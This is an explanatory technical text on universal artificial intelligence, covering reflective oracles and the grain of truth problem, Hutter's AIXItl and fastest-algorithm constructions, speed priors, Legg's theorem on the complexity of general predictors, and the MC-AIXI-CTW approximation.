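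AIXI learns by comparing its history with computable environments. An environment that reports the actions of a second AIXI would have to compute AIXI, which no program can do, so AIXI gives it no weight. AIXI may still predict such an opponent well for a while, but the guarantees that require the true environment to have positive weight do not apply. Game theorists call this the grain of truth condition.

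Adding the missing agent to the list can lead to an endless series of further additions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose two agents each have a list of possible opponents, and the first agent's policy is missing from the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs, so its best policy may change to one that is missing from the first agent's list. Adding that policy may change the first agent's best policy in turn. A solution has to be a collection of policies that already contains the best policy for an agent that uses the collection as its list of possible opponents.

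Stronger oracles fail for the same reason. Kusum notes that any ordinary oracle allows new hypotheses, and the best predictor for the enlarged class again lies outside that class. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) instead proposes an oracle that answers questions of the form "is the probability that this machine prints 1 greater than $p$?", where the machine may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may choose its answer at random.

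The random answers remove the kind of contradiction that defeated the halting test. A machine could query the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, and then print 1 only when the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would never print 1, and if it always answered no, the machine would always print 1, so both answers would be false. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, the case where random answers are allowed. *Reflective Oracles* proves that some oracle handles all such questions consistently, and Kusum notes that one such oracle is limit-computable.

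The oracle also handles programs that may run forever without giving an answer. Kusum's version of a reflective oracle divides the missing probability between 0 and 1, so the forecasts always add up to 1. Machines with access to the oracle form a class that contains its own best predictor. Kusum uses this to handle sequences in which only some bits follow a rule, such as the films and their labels. A hypothesis can use the rule for the labels and the predictor's own forecasts for the films, and still belong to the class.

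*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves the corresponding result for agents. The best policy for an agent that considers every environment computable with the oracle is itself computable with the oracle. Such an agent can therefore give a positive weight to a world that contains other agents as powerful as itself, which AIXI cannot do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this work to all computable games. No program can compute the oracle this solution needs, although a program can approach a limit-computable one.

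Meulemans and colleagues also change how the agent models the world. AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside, so none of its hypotheses describes the agent itself. Their agents consider whole universes that include the agent, and predict their own actions along with their percepts. An agent's action can then be evidence about what other agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can reason that the copy will choose as it does, and so cooperate. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes and recommends defecting, so the cooperative result depends on a disputed view of rational choice.

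To give these agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues construct the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to reflective oracles. They prove that this predictor exists and can consistently model universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. The framework gives positive weight to every computable universe, so the argument from the sequence that always contradicts the forecast applies here too, and no program can compute the predictor.

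## AIXItl, the version with limits on time and length

AIXI's definition ignores computing time, so Hutter also asked how good an agent can be when its time is limited. He introduced his answer, AIXItl, in the same 2000 report as AIXI, and chapter 6 of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains how it works. AIXItl considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Hutter would have preferred an agent that itself runs in time $t$ and is at least as intelligent as every other agent with that limit, but he suspected that none exists and settled for one that takes longer by a constant factor.

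### Why limiting the environments is not enough

The obvious approach is to keep AIXI's equation and drop every environment program that is longer than $l$ bits or slower than $t$ steps. The mixture is then computable, but the agent still has to search every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon. For the two-button box with three possible rewards and a horizon of 22 cycles, there are 6<sup>22</sup> (about 10<sup>17</sup>) sequences, and the agent has to evaluate each one under as many as 2<sup>l</sup> programs.

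Hutter's main objection is that the guarantee for this agent covers only rivals that plan by the same exhaustive search. In chess it would be better than any brute-force player with a time limit of $t$, but such a player plays very badly if $t$ is reasonable. His early short paper *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* concludes that time-limited mixtures are suitable for predicting sequences but fail for agents.

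This rejected design is easy to confuse with AIXItl. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) describes AIXItl as a version of AIXI with limits on its environment models, and proposes an agent without those limits. Katayama writes the models in a language whose programs always finish, so the agent never waits for one stuck in a loop. The agent calculates values to as many digits as it needs to tell which of two actions is better, and small random changes to the weights make exact ties almost impossible. This agent is computable, but it keeps AIXI's exhaustive planning, and any language whose programs always finish leaves out some computable environments.

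### Programs that estimate their own value

Hutter's construction instead limits the length and running time of the agents. A candidate program can choose its actions by any method, including exhaustive search, rules of thumb or no planning at all. In each cycle it reads the history and prints an action and a number $w$, its estimate of the total reward it would collect from now until the end of its life, averaged over all environments with AIXI's weights. The history contains the actions that AIXItl took, even where the candidate would have chosen differently, so a program that did badly early on can still take over later.

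AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate, so it needs some protection against false estimates. Without it, a program that printed "one trillion" in every cycle would always win, whatever its actions. Hutter therefore admits only programs that never overestimate themselves. He calls such a program a valid approximation, and the condition is

$$w_k \le V^{p}_{k} \quad\text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every possible history}$$

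where $V^p_k$ is the expected future reward of program $p$ under AIXI's mixture. The condition needs no lower limit, because a program that underestimates itself only loses the vote.

No program can compute $V^p_k$ exactly, but a candidate can find lower bounds on it by running some environment programs for a while and adding up the rewards it finds. The rewards it leaves out can't reduce the total, because rewards in Hutter's construction are never negative.

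In the toy decision with one cycle left, program X rewards pressing left, and Y and Z reward pressing right. A candidate that has run X can print "left" with an estimate of 4/64, and one that has run Y and Z can print "right" with an estimate of 3/64. A candidate that prints "left" with an estimate of 5/64 violates the condition because it overestimates the value of left. AIXItl would choose left, as AIXI does. If X ran so slowly that no candidate could discover its reward within $t$ steps, AIXItl would choose right. A candidate doesn't always have to run X itself, though. Hutter notes that a short, slow program often has a longer, faster equivalent, which a candidate can use if the proof of equivalence is not too hard.

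### The algorithm

AIXItl finds the valid approximations by searching for proofs in a fixed formal logic, where a proof is a list of formulas that a computer can check line by line. A third limit, $l_P$, sets the length of the proofs. The first three steps happen once, and the others repeat every cycle.

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it proves that some program is a valid approximation. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
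2. Discard all programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If it prints nothing within $t$ steps in some cycle, stop it and record an estimate of 0 with an arbitrary action.
4. Run every remaining program on the current history, continuing from its earlier calculations.
5. Carry out the action that comes with the highest estimate.
6. Receive the next percept, add it to the history and return to step 4.

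Running all short programs is an old idea, which Hutter compares to letting monkeys type until one of them produces Shakespeare or an AI program. The difficulty is recognising the right program. Hutter remarks in his course slides that picking it by hand would be cheating, because the person choosing would add their own intelligence. He regards the automatic selection rule, with its proven estimates, as the new part of AIXItl.

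### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem needs a way to compare agents, which Hutter calls the effective intelligence order. Program $p$ is effectively at least as intelligent as program $p'$ if, in every cycle and after every possible history, the estimate that $p$ prints is at least as high as the estimate that $p'$ prints. The theorem then states:

AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as any program that is at most $l$ bits long, takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, and has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits that it is a valid approximation.

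The proof is that any such $p$ is among the programs that AIXItl runs, and AIXItl adopts the highest estimate among them. The limits $l$, $t$ and $l_P$ must be fixed beforehand, but nobody needs to know $p$.

The order compares estimates, not rewards, so the theorem does not guarantee that AIXItl collects as much reward as $p$. Suppose that program A prints an estimate of 5 in the first cycle and would earn 9 if it stayed in control, while program B prints 1 in every cycle and would earn exactly 1. AIXItl starts with A. In the second cycle, A fails to work out a useful bound and prints 0, so AIXItl switches to B and earns 1 in total, although A alone would have earned 9. This happens even though neither program's estimates are too high and AIXItl has the highest estimate in both cycles.

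Hutter lists a related limitation, that a program must be able to continue a strategy that another program started. He points out that chess players usually find it very difficult to take over another player's game halfway through but can easily be replaced between games. He expects this to cause little trouble where the environment consists of separate episodes.

Hutter informally interprets the theorem to mean that if any computable solution to some or all AI problems exists, AIXItl is one. This holds only if the solution also produces high, provable estimates of its own value, which many good programs might not do.

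### Good programs that AIXItl misses

Every program has a version that meets the condition, because it can print an estimate of 0. This version will lose to any program with a positive estimate, even if its own actions are better. A strong chess program usually has some measure of how good its position is, but that measure assumes the rules of chess, while AIXItl needs a lower bound on the expected reward over all computable environments that fit the history. Hutter doubts that complex programs can find good actions without some form of justification, but concedes that they may be unable to turn it into a good estimate in reasonable time.

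Some other programs never overestimate themselves but are rejected because the logic contains no proof of this, or only a proof longer than $l_P$. A program is also rejected if it might overestimate itself on even one history, including a history that would never occur. Hutter describes an alternative in which the program checks its own estimate in each cycle and prints 0 whenever it cannot justify a higher one. The general proof is then easy, since it only has to show that the program performs this check.

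Raising AIXItl's limits would bring it closer to AIXI. Hutter shows that provable estimates can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable value, given enough time. In the early short paper he states that AIXItl's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but in the 2003 version he says only that he expects this "in some sense". Ties between actions are one reason for caution.

AIXItl assumes that its actions cannot change its own program, a limitation that Hutter does not list. A comment on the forum post *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* points out that if AIXItl's output were connected to its source code, the result would no longer be AIXItl. Another commenter expects the result to perform very poorly, because it would start to rewrite itself without a good model of what the changes do.

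### What it costs

There are about $2^l$ programs of at most $l$ bits, and each may run for $t$ steps, so a cycle takes up to about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. If $l$ is 100 and $t$ is one billion, this is about 10<sup>39</sup> steps. A computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need some 40 trillion years for each action, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program is also very short, equivalent to fewer than 13 characters of ordinary text.

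| Length limit $l$ | Time limit $t$ | Steps per cycle | Time at 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1 billion | 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> | about 1 second |
| 60 bits | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 37 years |
| 100 bits | 1 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>39</sup> | 40 trillion years |
| 100 bits | 1 | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 40,000 years |

A faster computer helps little, because doubling its speed raises $l$ by only one bit. Hutter accepts the factor $2^l$ as a known drawback of methods that run all short programs. He thinks that removing it without losing generality "will almost certainly be a very difficult task". The limit $t$ applies to each candidate program, not to AIXItl as a whole, which spends almost all its time on programs that lose the vote. By contrast, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts choosing which computations to run as part of an agent's work.

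The one-off search for proofs takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, since there are $2^{l_P}$ strings and checking each takes up to about $l_P^2$ steps. A proof about a program has to contain the program, so $l_P$ must be larger than $l$, and Hutter expects it to be much larger. With $l_P$ = 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, the search takes about 10<sup>307</sup> steps. Running the agent's cycles for any realistic lifetime would add almost nothing to that total.

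Hutter uses RSA encryption to show how limits on computing time matter. RSA encrypts a message with the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can decrypt it quickly, but finding them from their product is extremely slow. AIXI needs very little data to learn to decrypt, because the decryption rule is short and AIXI has no limit on computing time. AIXItl could in theory find the primes during its one-off search, but Hutter says no practical amount of time would be enough.

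Hutter concludes that AIXItl can be implemented directly only for toy environments, at best. He suggests replacing the blind search with better theorem provers or genetic algorithms, which improve programs by variation and selection. He writes that "we seem to have transferred the AI problem just to a different level", but he counts it as progress that only computational questions remain.

### The fastest algorithm for every well-defined problem

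A related construction replaces the factor $2^l$ with a factor of 5. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts from an exact specification of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it. Let $p$ be any program that provably solves the same problem, with a running time on input $x$ that is provably at most $t_p(x)$. Hutter's algorithm then solves the problem in time

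$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the limit $t_p(x)$ itself. The constants $c_p$ and $d_p$ depend on $p$ but not on $x$, and nobody has to know $p$ in advance.

The algorithm divides its time among three processes. The first gets 10 per cent and goes through all proofs, looking for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit. The second gets another 10 per cent and calculates these limits for the current input. The third gets 80 per cent and runs the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on until it finishes. The restarts can multiply the running time by up to four, and because this process gets only 80 per cent of the time, the total factor can reach five.

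Hutter's example is multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers. The textbook method takes about $2n^3$ steps, and Volker Strassen found one whose time grows only as $n^{2.81}$. For large enough $n$, and if the necessary proofs exist, Hutter's algorithm would start from only the textbook method and still run within five times the limit for Strassen's method, or for a faster one that nobody has discovered.

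The constants include the time spent searching for proofs. Hutter gives $c_p$ as $40 \cdot 2^{L+1}$ times a term of order $L^2$, where $L$ is the length in bits of the proof about $p$. Even for an implausibly short proof of 100 bits, this comes to about 10<sup>36</sup> steps, or 32 billion years at the speed used above. The algorithm needs this time only once if it stores its progress in the proof search, and it saves time only on inputs that would otherwise take even longer. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and suggests that better theorem provers might reduce them.

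Hutter's theorem has to ignore programs without a proof, because Manuel Blum proved that for some problems, every program has a much faster alternative. The theorem itself has no formal proof in the logic that the algorithm searches. Such a proof would show that the logic is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, and Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logic of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Hutter says that the theorem does not help at all with badly specified problems, such as driving well.

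### The speed prior

The speed prior changes the weights in Solomonoff's method so that slow programs count for less. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2000, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. According to *The New AI*, he started from the idea that all the data that no method can compute within $t$ steps should together have a probability at most inversely proportional to $t$. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes the prior as a monkey that must type a maximum running time before typing a program. If the program does not finish within that time, its output is empty.

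Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study Schmidhuber's prior and a simpler variant of their own:

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}\frac{2^{-\text{length}(p)}}{\text{time}(p,x)}$$

Here $\text{time}(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$, so doubling a program's running time halves its weight, just as adding one bit to its length does. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps gets a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, and a 12-bit program that takes 64 steps gets 2<sup>−18</sup>. The longer program gets four times the weight of the shorter one, whereas Solomonoff's weights would favor the shorter one by the same factor.

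Filan and colleagues prove guarantees for sequences that a program can print in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. On such a sequence, the number of mistakes either prior makes grows at most logarithmically with the length, while Solomonoff's method makes only finitely many. For partly random sequences, the new variant also has a guarantee if the probabilities are easy to compute. It was still an open question whether Schmidhuber's prior has one.

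Computing the priors is much harder than printing the sequences. The known method for Schmidhuber's prior takes time exponential in the length of the data, and the method for the variant takes doubly exponential time (an exponential in the exponent). Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time, even approximately. The proof adds a time limit to the earlier proof that Solomonoff's forecasts are incomputable. If either prior had a fast approximation, a program could use it to print the contradicting sequence in polynomial time. This is impossible because both priors make few mistakes on every sequence that can be printed in polynomial time.

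Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time on a sequence that is easy to compute, but the time bound that Filan and colleagues prove contains the factor $2^{2k}$, where $k$ is the length of the program that prints the sequence. This factor is about 10<sup>60</sup> for a 100-bit program. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) avoids the full calculation by using a version restricted to programs of a fixed length, which excludes every hypothesis that needs a longer program.

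An agent would need to plan as well as predict. Hutter notes in his slides that even with an efficient approximation of the mixture, searching over future actions and percepts takes time exponential in the horizon.

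## Why a general computable predictor cannot be simple

AIXItl and the speed priors are very slow, but unlimited computing time would not fully close the gap between Solomonoff's method and real programs. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that even with unlimited time, memory and data, no short program can learn to predict every computable sequence, or even all the simple ones. A predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of up to $n$ bits must itself take about $n$ bits to describe. Solomonoff's definition can be both short and general because it does not have to be computable.

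### What counts as learning a sequence

In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that reads any finite string of bits and returns one bit, its guess at the next. It has to return something for every string, so it may be slow but may never hang. A predictor $p$ learns a sequence $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ if there is a number $m$ such that

$$p(x_1\ldots x_k)=x_{k+1}\quad\text{for every } k\ge m$$

Nobody needs to know $m$. A predictor that makes a trillion mistakes and then no more has learned the sequence.

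By this standard, a predictor can learn sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a program that prints a million random bits followed by endless zeros must be about a million bits long, but the predictor that always guesses 0 learns this sequence. A slightly longer program can learn every sequence that repeats a fixed block, however long and irregular the block is.

Conversely, every computable sequence has at least one predictor that learns it, since a program that prints the sequence can predict it by ignoring the data and outputting the next bit. The difficulty is finding one predictor that learns many sequences.

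### The sequence that does the opposite

A predictor that guesses 0 at the start and then always repeats the last bit learns any sequence that eventually becomes constant. Running it and writing down the opposite of each guess produces the sequence 101010..., in which it predicts every bit wrongly.

A better predictor finds the previous occurrence of the latest bit and guesses whatever followed it then, or 0 if there was no previous occurrence. This one learns 101010… after two mistakes. Writing down the opposite of its guesses gives a different sequence:

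| Predictor | Learns | Wrong on every bit of |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last bit | 0000…, 1111… | 1010 1010 1010… |
| Copy what followed last time | 0000…, 1111…, 1010… | 110 1100 1100 1100… |

A third predictor could learn 1100 repeated as well, but the same construction would produce a sequence it fails to predict. The construction works on every computable predictor. The first bit, $x_1$, is the opposite of the predictor's guess on the empty string, $x_2$ is the opposite of its guess on $x_1$, and so on. The sequence is computable because the predictor always returns a guess, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. This is a diagonalisation argument.

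The trick is older than Legg's paper. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam wanted an inductive method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he showed that no method can meet both requirements.

Randomness helps a predictor only a little. If the predictor outputs probabilities, the opposing program outputs the less likely bit, as in the proof that Solomonoff's forecasts are incomputable. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, calculates each probability to within 1/6, which is enough to keep the expected error at one third or more in every cycle. Greater precision raises this lower bound towards one half, which is the expected error of a predictor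 that tosses a coin.

### The theorem

Legg added a measurement to this argument. The program that prints the opposing sequence consists of the predictor plus a short wrapper that runs it and flips its guesses. If the wrapper takes $c$ bits, the sequence $\omega$ satisfies

$$K(\omega)\le K(p)+c$$

where $c$ depends on the reference machine but not on the predictor. So every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence.

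Now let $C_n$ be the set of all sequences that some program of at most $n$ bits prints. Suppose that $p$ learns every sequence in $C_n$. It does not learn $\omega$, so $\omega$ lies outside $C_n$ and its description length is more than $n$. Combining this with the inequality above gives the theorem:

$$\text{if } p \text{ learns every sequence in } C_n,\text{ then } K(p)>n-c$$

The bound is almost the best possible, because Legg also constructs a predictor that learns all of $C_n$ and takes little more than $n$ bits. Let $h$ be the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that print forever. The predictor contains $n$ and $h$. After seeing $k$ bits, it runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have each printed $k+1$ bits. It then looks for one whose output starts with the observed bits and guesses the bit that this program printed next.

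An example with four programs shows what $h$ is for. A and B print forever, C prints three bits and then runs without printing any more, and D never prints anything, so $h$ is 2. While the predictor needs three bits or fewer, C may print them before B does, and the predictor may stop waiting too early. Once it needs four bits, only A and B can supply them, so it waits exactly as long as it must and never gets stuck waiting for C or D. The same holds for any $n$ when $k$ is large, because every program that eventually stops printing has then printed too few bits.

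There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of at most $n$ bits, so writing down $h$ takes at most $n+1$ bits, plus about $2\log_2(n+1)$ to mark where the number ends. For $n$ = 1,000, the predictor takes about 1,021 bits plus a constant, while the minimum is 1,000 bits minus a constant. Legg proves that a suitable $h$ exists for each $n$ but gives no way to find it. No single program could calculate $h$ from $n$, because a predictor containing that program instead of $h$ would be shorter than the theorem allows.

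Legg also shows that for every $n$ there is a single computable sequence, with a program only slightly longer than $n$ bits, that no predictor much shorter than $n$ bits can learn. The bound therefore does not come only from the number of sequences in $C_n$, although some of them are easy to learn on their own, like the million random bits followed by zeros. To construct the hard sequence, Legg takes the opposite of each prediction made by a combined predictor that always follows whichever short predictor has made the fewest mistakes so far. The short predictor being followed makes a mistake at every step, and since there are only finitely many short predictors, each of them must go on making mistakes for ever.

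Legg extends the conclusion to agents. An environment can show the bits of a sequence one at a time and give a reward of 1 for each correct guess, so an agent that does well in all such environments up to a given complexity contains a predictor to which the theorem applies. A very powerful computable agent is therefore complex too.

### Powerful predictors that nobody can certify

For large $n$, mathematicians cannot identify any of these predictors by proof. Given a consistent formal logic that can express statements such as "program $p$ learns every sequence in $C_n$", we can write a search program that goes through all proofs in the logic, stops at the first proof of such a statement for the given $n$, and prints $p$.

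The search program is short, since it contains a description of the logic, which has a fixed length, and the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits. If it found a proof, it would itself be a description of its output $p$, but the theorem requires any such description to be longer than $n-c$ bits. For large enough $n$ this is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. Although infinitely many predictors learn all of $C_n$, the logic cannot prove this of any of them. The argument follows Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Legg estimates that for reasonable logics and machines the limit applies once $n$ is on the order of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text.

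Legg's result rules out a proof that a particular program learns every sequence in $C_n$. A mathematician can still prove that a program learns some large and useful part of $C_n$, as Legg does for sequences that are not too slow to compute. The result therefore supports a narrower claim than his conclusion that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

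### Short programs that improve with more time

The theorem seems to conflict with a familiar fact about search. A few lines of code can run all short programs and keep those that fit the data, and the guesses improve the longer the code runs. Its power therefore appears to grow while its length stays the same.

The search program $S$ takes a history of $k$ bits and a number of steps $t$. It runs every program of up to $k$ bits for $t$ steps and finds the first, ordered by length and then alphabetically, that has printed the history followed by at least one more bit. $S$ returns the first bit which that program printed after the history, or 0 if no program qualifies. For a fixed history, more steps can only add qualifying programs, so the answer changes finitely many times and then settles. On every computable sequence, the settled answers are correct from some point on.

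But $S$ is not a predictor in Legg's sense, because somebody has to choose $t$. Suppose a rule $f(k)$ chooses it. The following steps show how long the description of $f$ must be.

1. Assume that $f$ is computable and gives enough time. For every program of up to $n$ bits that prints for ever, $f(k)$ steps suffice to print $k+1$ bits, at least from some $k$ onwards.
2. Take any sequence in $C_n$, and let $q$ be the first program in the search order that prints it. Only finitely many programs come before $q$. Each of them prints a wrong bit at some point or stops printing altogether, so from some cycle onwards none of them qualifies.
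3. From then on $q$ comes first, and step 1 gives it enough time. Every later guess is correct, so $S$ combined with $f$ learns every sequence in $C_n$.
4. The combination is a computable predictor. Its program consists of a program for $f$ and the fixed code of $S$, which takes some number of bits $d$. (The program for $f$ has to mark its own end so that the two can be joined.) The theorem then gives $K(f)+d>n-c$, or

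$$K(f)>n-c-d$$

So a rule that gives enough time for all programs of up to $n$ bits takes about $n$ bits to describe. One rule of nearly this length runs the programs until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits and counts the steps. Almost all of its description is the number $h$.

A fast-growing time limit does not make a predictor general if the limit has a short description. Legg considers a predictor that runs each program for about $2^k$ steps, and shows that it learns every sequence whose $k$-th bit can be computed in fewer than $2^k$ steps for all sufficiently large $k$. He notes that $2^{2^k}$ or any other computable limit would work similarly. If $f(k)=2^{2^k}$ takes 100 bits to write and $c+d$ is 2,000 bits, then some program of at most 2,100 bits prints forever but exceeds the time limit infinitely often.

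The conflict disappears once the choice of when to stop $S$ counts as part of the method. If a user makes that choice, the code is short, but the choice supplies information that the code lacks. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about any attempt to approximate Solomonoff's method. If a computable procedure decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is no longer universal. Otherwise, no one can carry out the method. The derivation above adds to his dilemma a measure, in bits, of the information required. AIXItl contains very little of that information, since its limits on length and time are numbers that usually take a few dozen bits to write, and the theorem applies to it as to any other short program.

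### Bayesian learners and their lists

Many learning methods, including Solomonoff's, start with a weighted list of hypotheses and update the weights as data arrive. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) presents guarantees for these Bayesian learners alongside the negative theorems. If the true hypothesis is on the list with weight $w$, a learner that averages over all hypotheses has a total expected error of at most $\ln(1/w)$, where the error in each cycle measures the distance between the forecast and the true probabilities. For a weight of $2^{-20}$, this bound is about 14. A learner that always follows the single most probable hypothesis has a bound of $21/w$, or about 22 million for the same weight. Its total error is often much lower, but in some cases it grows in proportion to $1/w$.

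All these guarantees require the true hypothesis to be on the list, and Bayesian learning can fail badly when it is not. A list of every computable hypothesis would be safe, but the halting problem prevents any program from producing exactly that list. The smallest class that includes them all and that a program can list also contains hypotheses that stop making predictions. With that class, as with Solomonoff's method, a computer can only approximate the forecasts. Legg and colleagues conclude that there is "no hope" for a general learning algorithm that is both computable and able to learn any computable data. A computable learner needs a shorter list, and Legg's theorem limits how much any such list can cover.

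### How much the theorem rules out

The bound does not depend much on how strictly learning is defined. Legg's definition seems strict, since a predictor that errs only at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on fails it even though its error rate falls to zero. However, a predictor gets every bit of its opposing sequence wrong, so the same proof shows that a predictor needs more than $n-c$ bits even to guess correctly *once* on each sequence in $C_n$.

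The theorem applies only to predictors that must succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity. The sequence that defeats a predictor is generated by a program that contains a copy of the predictor and runs it before choosing each bit. This describes an opponent who has the predictor's code and a faster computer, which can happen in a contest between machines. It is an odd model of the weather or of English text, neither of which depends on the predictor's code. The theorem sets no minimum length for a program that predicts these well.

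The sequences that force a predictor to be long are extremely slow to compute. Legg's predictor with $2^k$ steps has a fixed length, and it learns everything that a program of any length can print within that limit. Any sequence that needs a complex predictor must therefore repeatedly take longer than that limit to compute. Legg calls such sequences practically impossible to compute. If the data come from a process that runs at a reasonable speed, some short predictor eventually learns them. However, that predictor takes exponentially long to run and may need a vast amount of data. Legg suggests that a more useful theory would restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and would also consider how quickly a predictor learns.

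Leshem follows part of this suggestion. He considers the primitive-recursive predictors, which are those that a programmer can write using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Such programs always finish, so a computer can list them all, and the class is far larger than anything practical. Leshem constructs one computable predictor that competes with every member of the list on every sequence. It takes a weighted vote, in which predictors that have done badly lose weight, and it adds predictor number $e$ to the vote only after $2^e-1$ bits. After $N$ bits, its total expected error exceeds that of predictor $e$ by at most

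$$2^e+C\sqrt{N}\,(1+\ln(e+2))$$

where $C$ is a constant. Divided by $N$, this excess shrinks to zero. For predictor number 50, however, the first term alone is about 10<sup>15</sup>, so the guarantee is worth nothing until the sequence is longer than that.

Leshem's predictor has a short description, and its average error falls to zero on every primitive-recursive sequence, including ones with arbitrarily long programs. This is consistent with Legg's theorem because the sequence it fails to predict is not primitive recursive. No primitive-recursive predictor could predict all these sequences, because the one it fails on would itself be primitive recursive.

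The class also contains a text-compression method called Prediction by Partial Matching, which counts what has followed each recent string of symbols. Consider a computable random source whose statistics stay the same over time and show up in full in one long run. On typical data from such a source, this method approaches the lowest error rate any predictor can achieve, and so does Leshem's predictor. A rule that fits in a few lines is therefore enough for these sources, although it may need a very long run of data to get close to that rate.

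## MC-AIXI-CTW and later working approximations

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, the first version of AIXI that could run in reasonable time. The agent approximates the learning and planning parts of AIXI's equation separately. To learn, it replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with a mixture of small trees that predict the next bit from the last $D$ bits, using a counting method similar to Prediction by Partial Matching. To plan, it samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures, whereas AIXI searches all of them. It ran on a workstation and learned several small games without being told the rules.

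### Predicting from the last few bits

MC-AIXI-CTW records its whole history in bits. In rock-paper-scissors, the action, observation and reward take two bits each, so every cycle adds six bits. A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit by reading this record backwards from the end. In an example from Veness and colleagues, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1 if the last bit was 1. If the last bit was 0, the probability also depends on the bit before it, and is 0.3 if that bit was 1 and 0.5 if it was 0. After 1110, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.3.

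The agent has to learn these probabilities. Each leaf of the tree, meaning each end point of a branch, counts the bits that have followed its context. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives the next 1 a probability of

$$\frac{b+1/2}{a+b+1}$$

This is 1/2 before any data, 3/4 after a single 1 and 5/6 after two.

The agent does not know the right shape for the tree either, so it averages over every shape up to depth $D$, giving more weight to simple shapes, as Solomonoff gives more weight to short programs. Each shape has a code with a 1 for each node that branches, a 0 for each node that stops early, and nothing for nodes at depth $D$, where every branch has to stop. A shape with a code of $n$ bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup>. If $D$ is 2, the example tree has the code 101, so its weight is 1/8.

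The number of tree shapes grows very fast with the maximum depth $D$. A tree either stops at the root or branches into two subtrees of depth up to $D-1$, so each number in the table below is one more than the square of the number for the previous depth.

| Maximum depth $D$ | Shapes in the average | Nodes to update for each new bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 26 | 4 |
| 6 | 210 billion | 7 |
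| 96 | a number with over 10<sup>28</sup> digits | 97 |

### Averaging all the trees at once

The last column of the table is so small because of context tree weighting, a data-compression method that Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995. It keeps one full tree of depth $D$ in which every node, not only every leaf, counts the bits that have followed its context. Let $P_{kt}^n$ be the probability that the counting formula at node $n$ has given to all those bits together. The weighted probability of a node is

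$$P_w^n=\begin{cases}P_{kt}^n & \text{at depth } D\\[4pt] \tfrac12 P_{kt}^n+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $n0$ and $n1$ are the two nodes below $n$. Half of the weight goes to stopping at this node and half to looking one bit further back. The value at the root is the average over all the trees.

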